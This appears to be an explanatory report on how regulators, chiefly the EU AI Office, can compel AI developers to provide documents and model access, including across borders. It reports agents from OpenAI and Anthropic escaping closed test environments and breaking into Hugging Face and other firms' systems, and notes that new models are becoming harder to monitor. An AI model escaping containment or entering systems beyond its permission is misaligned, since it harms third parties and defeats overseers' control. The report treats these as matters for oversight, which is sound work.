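# Legal powers to compel model access and information from AI developers across borders

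## What compelled access means and who can be compelled

Compelled access is access that a public authority can force a company to give. For example, a tax office can demand accounts and a food inspector can enter a kitchen, and a business that refuses faces a fine or court action. In artificial intelligence, the authority wants documents or answers to questions from the developer, the firm that trains a model, or a chance to test the model itself. Most of the interest centres on general-purpose AI models, the European Union's legal term for models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that can do a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into many products. American companies train most of the leading ones and people use them nearly everywhere, so the government that wants information and the developer that holds it are often in different countries.

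### What only the developer holds

An outsider can type questions into a chatbot and judge the replies, but the developer holds most of what a safety regulator would want to know. It keeps the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it. It also keeps its own test results, incident logs, unreleased models, and usually the computers needed for proper testing. Business Standard reported in *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly* (2026) that a UN scientific panel reached a similar view in a preliminary report this year. The panel found that companies design most current safety tests, which leaves governments dependent on what developers choose to disclose.

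An incident in July 2026 showed how much outsiders depend on developers for information. During a test, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. No customer had these agents yet, so outsiders had no product to examine, and Hugging Face could study only its own side of the attack. The other break-ins that came to light in the following months also involved agents that customers did not yet have. As Biometric Update noted in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, they all happened in testing.

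One outside investigation followed. Its terms, as listed in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), gave three researchers six days at OpenAI's offices to address seven questions agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could strike non-public information from the report. According to Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers at first had only two days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below that of human researchers.

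Some developers publish their models' weights, so nobody needs permission to test those models. Goyal and colleagues ran part of their research on four of them. But the weights don't include training records or incident logs, and running a large model takes expensive hardware. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the means of testing belong largely to the firms being tested or to institutions in a few well-resourced countries. Their main example is a 2025 joint exercise of national AI safety institutes. Kenya's institute built test tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. The records include no case of Kenya running a model itself. Adan and colleagues also list the EU AI Office among the participants that ran tests others had designed, even though it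 has legal power over developers, so a right to demand access may not come with the ability to use it.

### Documents, answers and model access

Documents are the easiest thing to demand because regulators already know how to read them. An AI developer's documents include test reports, training records, incident logs, and minutes of the meetings where managers decided to release a model. But the company wrote them, so they omit any test it never ran and any bad result it never recorded.

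An authority can learn some of what nobody wrote down by sending the company written questions or interviewing the engineers who did the work. Lawyers call a formal demand for documents or answers a "request for information", though some of these requests are backed by fines.

Model access means the ability to test or examine the model itself. The most limited form lets an outsider send inputs through an API, an interface that returns the model's outputs without handing over its weights. Deeper access adds the probabilities the model gave to each possible word, then the activations (the numbers that pass between the model's internal layers), and finally the weights. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also ask for access to training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews, with more access when the auditor needs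 to be more certain.

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how deep an authority's access to a model must go. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how far into the target model each auditor could see, how many queries it could use, and how large it was. When the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than a deeper view. When it had to detect that a developer had reported a false response in place of the model's real one, access to the internal layers was decisive. When it had to catch language models lying, the first level of internal access mattered most, and a deeper view did not always help with kinds of lies it had not trained on.

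These are laboratory results. The first two tasks used small models the researchers had built themselves, and no company was trying to hide anything from them. Still, the results bear on what a law should let an authority demand. A regulator can learn a good deal through an API with a generous query allowance if it trusts the developer's replies, but it needs to see inside the model if it suspects the developer of faking them. A company has more reason to fake replies when it is compelled to give access than when it volunteers. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with the weights and training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to an API did not.

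Developers resist compelled access for reasons that are partly fair. Outsiders have used even API access to work out a model's characteristics, extract training data and train cheaper copies. A legal power to demand access therefore needs rules on who can see which information.

### Voluntary agreement, contract and legal compulsion

Developers have voluntarily given nearly all the deeper access that outsiders have today. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI describes its arrangements with the two main government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, as voluntary agreements. A developer can decline to sign such an agreement without being fined. Companies usually give outside evaluators limited model access, technical information and time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability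 Evaluations* (2026).

A contract is firmer because a court can enforce it, but it contains only the terms the developer accepted. Brundage and colleagues found that developers typically grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce did publish its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December 2026, its staff may use a handful of OpenAI's models, at least one of them unreleased, and read the models' raw reasoning. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff, supplies their devices and pays for the computing. It can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about unreleased models. Transluce can still report which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It warns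 that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

Three other organisations have agreements with OpenAI, which announced the group in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a broad list of what OpenAI offers, from source code and training data to talks with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. But Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, reported that one assessor, Apollo Research, must accept that OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security or intellectual property and can choose which staff Apollo speaks to.

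Anthropic went further the month before, when it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, subject to redactions of material such as customer data and details of model architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything itself because some of the material would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

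METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors, but its assessment there will be narrower than the one it had proposed. The same evaluator thus gets different access at the two companies, depending on what each was willing to grant. A generous developer may well give an evaluator more access than any current law could compel, but a developer with something to hide can offer poor terms or none.

Legal compulsion takes that choice away. A statute gives an authority the right to demand access or information, and refusal can lead to a fine, a court order or, in some systems, prosecution. However, the authority can demand only what the statute covers. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, which its law defines narrowly around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside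 this definition, so it did not have to be reported.

Consent and compulsion are harder to separate in practice, because companies bargain differently when they expect a law to follow. OpenAI linked its new assessments to a pledge that it and other companies had made in a White House accord in September, and it made the assessments amid public anger over the summer's incidents.

### Binding a state and binding a company

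A government that wants to compel a developer inside its own borders needs a suitable law and competent officials. An international body needs more, because states create such bodies by treaty, and a treaty binds the states that join it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out the general rules, a treaty creates no duties for a state outside it unless that state consents. Companies are not parties to treaties, so OpenAI's staff could turn away an international inspector whose only authority was a treaty without breaking any law, unless American law had given that treaty force inside the United States.

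Even the UN Security Council, whose decisions all member states must carry out, generally relies on those states' laws to bind companies. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, can each veto its decisions.

Companies obey the law of places that can punish them, which are those where they have offices, staff, bank accounts or customers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had got round their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody for 18 days. One directive from the developer's host state (the state where it is based) had ended access worldwide. No UN body could have done that, and the governments of the users abroad had no say in it. According to *UN Approaching AI From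 Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026), Washington then let about a hundred American institutions regain access to Anthropic's most capable model.

International law generally binds states and leaves companies to national law, but two exceptions are useful here. Member states of the European Union have given it the power to make laws that apply directly to companies, without national legislation. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also lets the International Seabed Authority inspect mining installations on the deep seabed. The Authority can do so because that seabed lies outside every state's territory, so no host state can block the inspections, whereas data centres are located within states' territory.

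### Three arrangements that already work

The most direct arrangement is a regulator with its own power over firms. Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models and evaluate the models. It can also order measures up to and including a model's withdrawal from the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The EU has leverage over American companies because they want to sell in Europe. It has less leverage if a company is ready to leave, or if the evidence and staff are all in California and the company will not cooperate.

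Nuclear and chemical inspections work through states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) cannot fine companies. Instead, a state agrees by treaty to admit their inspectors, then passes an implementing law that extends this duty to people and companies in its territory. If a plant owner refuses entry, the state must secure access or be in breach of the treaty. Accascina takes the IAEA as the model for AI because its inspectors work inside the facilities and give states without nuclear programmes an assurance that none of them could produce alone. However, this system depends on the host state, which may be the party with something to conceal.

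Financial regulators can obtain records from abroad without an inspectorate. When a securities regulator in one country needs records from a bank in another, it asks its counterpart there, which uses its own legal powers to get the records and passes them on. The bank deals only with an authority it already has to obey, and no foreign official exercises power on another state's soil. However, the counterpart can use only the powers it has. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models with the developers' consent, so a foreign authority that asked it for help would get no more than the developers had already agreed to give, although other American agencies may hold stronger powers.

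### No international body can compel a developer today

As of the start of December 2026, no international body outside the EU can compel an AI developer to hand over documents or open a model to testing. In July, Accascina found no multilateral organisation with technical staff able to examine a laboratory's work, and there have been proposals and meetings since. The UN General Assembly established two AI bodies in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their task as assessing evidence and building agreement between countries. The network of national AI safety institutes runs joint tests and compares methods but has no authority over companies.

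China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Its founding agreement can bind only the states that signed it, whatever its terms, and a demand on a developer would still need a basis in the law of a state with jurisdiction over that company.

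The closest thing to a plan for an agency is a joint call that the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched on 21 September and that 22 political leaders have endorsed. They want mandatory testing before release, and they ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Their statement is not binding and creates no agency (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), and neither the United States nor China signed it. Two days later, at the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of advanced AI, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). The General Assembly will discuss the subject again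 at an informal meeting on 15 December, before a session of the Global Dialogue in May 2027.

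## What the EU AI Office can demand from AI developers

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, gives the EU AI Office powers to check whether developers are meeting their duties under the law. A developer that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must normally keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* lists biological incidents, cyber offences and AI acting outside human control among these harms. These duties have applied since August 2025, a year before the Office could enforce them.

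The Office is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, so a demand from the Office is a demand from the Commission. The Office's staff deal with developers day to day, and the Commission takes the formal decisions, including decisions to impose fines.

### From conversation to formal request

Until August 2026, the Office could ask AI developers for information and model access but could not require them to provide it. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to its Mythos model. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, the British AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly. Anthropic did offer Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, Agence Europe reported. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said at the time that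 developers would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, model access from August.

The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues", in which the Office discusses with developers how they assess and reduce risks, as a "first tool of choice". The Act adds a "structured dialogue", which the Office may, but need not, open before it demands documents, requests access to a model or asks for corrective measures. Before requesting access, for example, it can ask about the developer's internal tests and safeguards. A developer does not risk a fine merely for declining to talk, but the Office can then send a formal request.

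Developers have some reason to cooperate early. Christoph notes that the Commission has told developers to expect more requests for information if they don't sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary and sets out ways to meet the Act's duties. Many developers have signed, and Meta is the best-known company that did not.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission formally request the documentation that the Act requires a developer to write, and any additional information the Commission needs to judge whether the developer is complying. This additional information can include which tests the developer ran and what they found, even if the developer never wrote up the results.

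Each request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what is wanted, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can also send a request on behalf of the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office, if the panel shows that it needs the information for its work. A lawyer may reply for the developer, but the developer remains responsible for any errors.

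The Commission can use Article 91 only to request information for checking compliance with the Act, not to learn about a company's research in general. It can send the request only to the developer or to the EU representative that a foreign developer must appoint. Article 91 doesn't let the Commission summon an engineer for questioning, or demand records from the cloud company that hosts a model or the outside firm that tested it.

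### Access to the model itself

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the Office evaluate a model if the information it gathered under Article 91 was not enough to judge whether the developer is complying. This ground applies to every general-purpose AI model. The Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. A developer gains little by sending incomplete answers, because they allow the Office to ask for access to the model.

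The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, but only if the Act classes that model as posing such a risk. It would typically do so after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Scientific Panel. The article allows these evaluations "in particular" after such an alert, so the Office does not have to wait for one. It also does not have to request information first, and could evaluate a model quickly if it learned of a dangerous capability.

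Article 92 itself mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The detail is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the Commission requests access, it must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. The access may include:

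- an API;
- "internal access", a term the regulation does not define;
- source code, the software written to build and run the model;
- the model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the system state during an interaction with the model, which evaluators may inspect and modify.

This list is not exhaustive, and the Commission can ask for any level of access that the developer gives its own employees. On paper, that goes well beyond OpenAI's voluntary arrangements with outside assessors, whose requests OpenAI can refuse. However, the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a dispute about a missing copyright policy would hardly justify a demand for the model's weights.

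The Commission may also set minimum requirements for the speed and capacity of the connection, and the developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. Without such rules, a developer could technically comply by offering an interface so slow that evaluators could run only a few tests. Goyal and colleagues found that for some tests the number of queries mattered more than deeper access to the model, so these technical conditions can determine whether an evaluation is worth doing.

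The Commission may require a developer to disable logs that would record the Commission's use of the model, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that could read these logs would know which weaknesses the evaluators were looking for, and could prepare its answers or adjust the model. But companies also use logs to detect theft, and the regulation contains no rule on who bears the loss if secrets leak while logging is off. A developer asked to give access to its weights would probably raise this point.

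The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list or by public procurement, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts between the expert and a developer over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security.

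The developer under evaluation can object to an expert with reasons, but it has no veto, unlike OpenAI in its pilot with Transluce.

These independence rules may be hard to apply because few people can evaluate an advanced model, and many of them work for organisations that developers pay. Marius Hobbhahn, whom the European Commission lists as a panel member, co-founded Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's chosen assessors. Such ties do not automatically exclude an expert under the regulation, but the Commission must consider them. It may run short of experts if it applies the rule strictly, but a loose reading gives the developer grounds to object.

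### Corrective measures and interim orders

If the Commission finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can use Article 93 to require the developer to comply or to reduce the risk. In the most serious cases it can restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer can offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission may then make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds to act. Christoph compares this procedure to settlements in EU competition law. If the developer breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen any proceedings it had closed.

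In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence on its face points to one. The interim measures can include keeping a model off the market, and the Commission does not have to evaluate the model first.

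The power to impose interim measures may also be the one most open to challenge. The Commission created it in an implementing regulation, relying on clauses in Articles 92 and 101 of the Act that let it lay down detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. Neither article mentions interim measures. A developer that lost access to the European market overnight could argue that the Commission had given itself a power the Act does not contain, and the EU's Court of Justice would have to decide.

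### Fines

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit only for developers with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph calculates that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum would be €15 million, or three quarters of a year's revenue. The Commission has to keep any fine proportionate, so a small company is unlikely to face the maximum for a minor breach. The percentage applies to the previous year's turnover, so the limit for a fast-growing company lags behind its current size.

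The same ceiling applies to a developer that refuses to cooperate. Under *Article 101*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, ignores a request for information, gives incorrect or incomplete answers, denies access to a model or fails to carry out a measure. The article sets no lower ceiling for refusing information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1 percent or €7.5 million. He may have taken that figure from Article 99(5). According to the legal news site Mondaq, that provision covers misleading information about AI systems given to national authorities and certification bodies.

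Setting the same maximum fine for concealing evidence as for the breach itself helps deter concealment. If the maximum were 1 percent for concealment and 3 percent for the breach, a developer with damaging evidence might save money by withholding it.

Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. The developer can see the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' business secrets removed, and a small group of its outside lawyers and experts can read nearly the whole file under confidentiality terms. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as sending a request, restarts that period, up to a total of ten years,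 not counting time the case spends in court.

The Commission does not appear to have the power to impose daily penalties on an AI developer for as long as it refuses to comply. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, but the sentence that gives the Commission its power refers only to fines. The implementing regulation mentions such payments only in its rules on time limits. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, explicitly allows the Commission to impose them. Without daily penalties, if a developer pays a fine and still refuses, the Commission would have to begin work on another fine or turn to measures against the model.

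### On-site inspections cover systems, not models

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and gave the Office the power to inspect companies on site. *Article 75a*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows officials to enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, the national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether it is necessary.

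However, this power covers only AI systems, meaning products that people use, and not the models themselves. It is also limited to the systems the Office supervises, which are those that a developer or its corporate group builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For models, the Office has no right of entry under Article 91, Article 92 or the implementing regulation. The nearest equivalent is access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, which the developer has to provide. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it but cannot enter its premises.

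An inspection of a product might turn up evidence about the model behind it. The Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which also contains the rules on models. A company could dispute the use of this evidence to enforce those rules, especially if the inspection looked like a pretext. The inspection power ends at the EU's borders, so officials could inspect a sales office in Dublin but not a laboratory in San Francisco.

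### The first requests

The Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent information requests to AI developers. Mätzler, whose law firm represents developers that deal with the Office, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so 24 August is more likely.

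The Commission sent one set of requests about safety to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Virkkunen described these requests to the Scientific Panel on 9 October. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the first topic was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Commission also asked how developers use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release.

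The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not joined the informal talks with the Office. They had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules and supply the missing summaries. Authors and publishers could then see whether a developer may have used their work. According to Borak, the companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

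According to Mätzler, the August requests were titled "Simple request for information", which raises the question of whether companies had to answer them. When the Office investigates an AI system, a company may decline a "simple request", and only a request made by formal decision is compulsory. Article 91, which covers models, does not make this distinction, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with an Article 91 request. Mondaq describes the August requests as legally binding, which fits the text of the Act better. Nobody seems to have tested this. Virkkunen told reporters in November that all the companies had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

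The questions about secure environments were relevant to recent incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed at the end of that month that its models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express reported that both developers had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public. An official said at the time that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

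The AI Office reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, although accounts of the timing differ. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating the two companies over the break-ins. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, the Office sent the requests after judging the documents that the companies had volunteered to be insufficient. Virkkunen did not name the companies in her speech that day.

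In Lisbon on 9 November, she gave four journalists a somewhat different sequence of events. She said the Commission had sent general questions to the largest developers in August, and had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents only the previous Friday, 6 November. She described investigations as something the Commission could still open, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The "investigation" in the October headlines was therefore probably a set of requests, not a formal case against either company.

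In November, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said that companies report incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. An information request cannot reveal incidents that the developer never noticed. To find those, the Office would need the logs or the model itself. Article 92 is meant to provide that access, if the Act applies to models in testing.

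### The dispute over models still in testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, so a laboratory can experiment without first meeting the obligations that apply to a product. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the summer's tests were meant to stay inside closed environments.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, argues that the exemption covers the break-ins. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks its drafters did not foresee agents escaping from a test, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to claim that an agent's escape meant the company had put it into service.

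A Commission official who spoke anonymously to Euronews accepted part of this argument. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official believes this happened with Hugging Face, which operates globally, and Bot Mutiny notes that the incident also affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

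Scannell and the Commission disagree about what ends the exemption. Scannell looks at what the developer did, and a developer that only ran a test has not put anything on the market, whereas the Commission looks at the effect. Scannell's reading is closer to the Act's wording, because an agent that breaks into a website is not a product offered for sale. The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since the law obliges developers to guard against AI acting outside human control, and an escape from a test is a plain example of that. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* suggests that the Commission's broad interpretation could lead to its first legal clashes with the companies.

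Whether the Act applied to the July tests would affect the Commission's requests for information as well as any fine. Under Article 91, the Commission may ask only for what it needs to check compliance with the Act. If the Act did not apply to the tests, a developer could refuse questions about them, and a court might overturn a fine for the refusal. But the Commission could also argue that it needs the answers to check compliance for models already on the European market. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such models, and the Act's duties on security, outside testing and monitoring apply to them. Information about how a company contains its agents can show whether it is meeting these duties, even if the agent that escaped ran on an unreleased model.

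The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot fine them over the Hugging Face break-in because it took place before 2 August, when the Commission's power to fine began. The duties already applied, so a court might have to decide whether the Commission can fine a company for conduct before that date.

Even if the Commission won, its reading would leave much of AI development outside the Office's powers. The Office would have no authority over a dangerous model that stayed inside a laboratory, or over one that escaped and harmed only people outside the EU. It could act only after an escaped model had done damage in the EU.

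### No evaluation so far

The Commission does not appear to have used its stronger powers as of early December 2026. Reports of its enforcement describe requests for information and follow-up questions, but no Article 92 decision, fine or court case. In an open letter that Uuk summarised on 24 November, the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to back full enforcement, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also asked for more capacity to check developers' claims, for example about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations.

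Slow progress would not be unusual. The Commission opened its first Digital Services Act cases against large platforms within months of starting enforcement, but Christoph notes that none of them led to a fine in the first year.

The Office also has limited staff. Before the powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose AI models. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

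## Enforcing an information demand against a company in another country

No foreign developer has yet openly refused the Office's requests, so nobody knows how far the Commission could force an answer.

International law treats making a rule and enforcing it as separate powers. A state may make rules about conduct abroad that has a real connection to it, such as a foreign company's sales to its residents. It may not enforce those rules on another state's territory without that state's consent, so its officials cannot search an office or seize a server there. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, made this distinction in the *Lotus* case of 1927.

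Governments disagree about whether a foreign regulator may mail a demand to a company in their territory. Some tolerate such a letter, while others regard any order backed by a penalty as enforcement that should go through their own authorities.

### What the EU can reach

Under Article 2, the EU's AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, regardless of where it is established, where it trained the model or where it keeps its records. A laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou that offers its model in the EU therefore has the same basic duties as one in Paris.

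Article 54 requires a developer from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before putting a model on the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. *Article 54* exempts developers that publish their model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence, unless the model presents a systemic risk. The Office can write to the representative as well as, or instead of, the developer, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). Writing to a representative in the EU largely avoids the dispute over sending orders across a border.

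But the representative has little to hand over beyond its copies of the technical documentation, which it keeps for ten years. The test logs and the weights stay with the developer. The fines in Article 101 fall on developers, not on representatives. A representative that suspects a breach of the Act must resign and tell the Office why, according to the summary in *Article 54 authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*. This would warn the Office, but a developer that chose to defy the Office could soon have no representative.

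A fine is easier to enforce than the demand itself. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, national courts enforce the Commission's fines without reopening the merits, so bailiffs can pursue a company's bank accounts and property in any member state. Depending on national law, they may also collect money that European customers owe the company. If a subsidiary owns all the European assets, the developer could argue that those assets cannot be used to pay the parent's fine. EU competition law treats a corporate group as one business for this purpose, but Article 101 of the AI Act refers only to "providers".

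Restricting market access is probably the strongest way to enforce an information demand against a foreign company. Fines are capped, whereas a company barred from the European market loses all its sales there for as long as the ban lasts.

### Nuctech and the mailboxes in China

Regulators may also be able to obtain a foreign company's files through its EU subsidiary. The leading case concerns Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In April 2024 Commission officials inspected its offices in Poland and the Netherlands under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, a law against foreign state support that distorts competition in the EU. They asked to see several employees' mailboxes. Nuctech refused, saying the emails were on its parent company's servers in China (Squire Patton Boggs, *Court order highlights the European Commission's extensive dawn raid powers*, 2024). The Commission told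 the company to preserve the mailboxes and repeated its demand.

Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for foreign subsidies* puts the maximum fine for obstruction under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation at 1 percent of annual turnover, plus up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The AI Act appears to lack such a daily penalty.

Nuctech's European companies asked the EU's General Court to annul the inspection decision. They argued that the Commission could not demand information from a company outside the EU and that compliance would force them to break Chinese law, including criminal law. They also asked the court to suspend the demands until it ruled. The court's president refused in August 2024, and the Court of Justice upheld the refusal in March 2025. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026), the judges treated possible Chinese fines as a financial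 loss from which the companies could recover, and found the threat of criminal sanctions or lost licences too uncertain to justify a suspension.

An analysis published by NYU points to another part of the 2024 order, where the court saw no evidence that the local subsidiaries were unable to open the data held in China. Other multinationals may therefore be safer if their European staff really cannot access the files.

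On 15 May 2026, a month after the court heard the main case, China's justice ministry declared the EU's demands unlawful. Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into Chinese company constitutes unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the ministry also barred any organisation or individual from complying with the demands or helping to carry them out. Nuctech now has the kind of concrete evidence that the judges had found missing. The court could still decide that a foreign government may not exempt companies from EU law by forbidding them to obey it, since otherwise any government could protect its companies this way.

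The General Court had not ruled by mid-June and appears not to have done so since. The Commission's wider investigation, opened in December 2025, also continues. Simmons & Simmons expect the ruling to affect other areas in which the Commission investigates companies remotely, possibly including AI law.

For AI developers, the ruling would matter most in an inspection of a product under Article 75a. If the Commission wins, its officials inspecting a Dublin office could argue for access to any file the staff there can open, including files stored in California. A developer might respond by cutting off its European employees' access to sensitive material, which would make it somewhat less efficient but leave inspectors with much less to find. If the Commission loses, a developer could protect its records by keeping them on servers in its home country.

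Other courts have read such powers more narrowly. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court decided that the Serious Fraud Office could not compel KBR, an American engineering company with a British subsidiary, to produce documents it held abroad, because Parliament had not made clear that the power covered foreign companies' documents overseas. A law meant to apply abroad needs to say so explicitly, as Article 2 does for the AI Act's duties.

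### Defiance and delay in Britain and Australia

Britain has demanded information from a company that says it has no presence there. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which makes it a crime to ignore an information notice. In April 2025 it sent a notice to 4chan, an American message board, asking for the risk assessment that the Act required. Ofcom relied on 4chan's own advertising figures, which showed that more than 7 percent of its 20 million monthly visitors were British. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) quotes the court's summary of the dispute, including the site's claim to have no presence, operations or infrastructure outside the United States.

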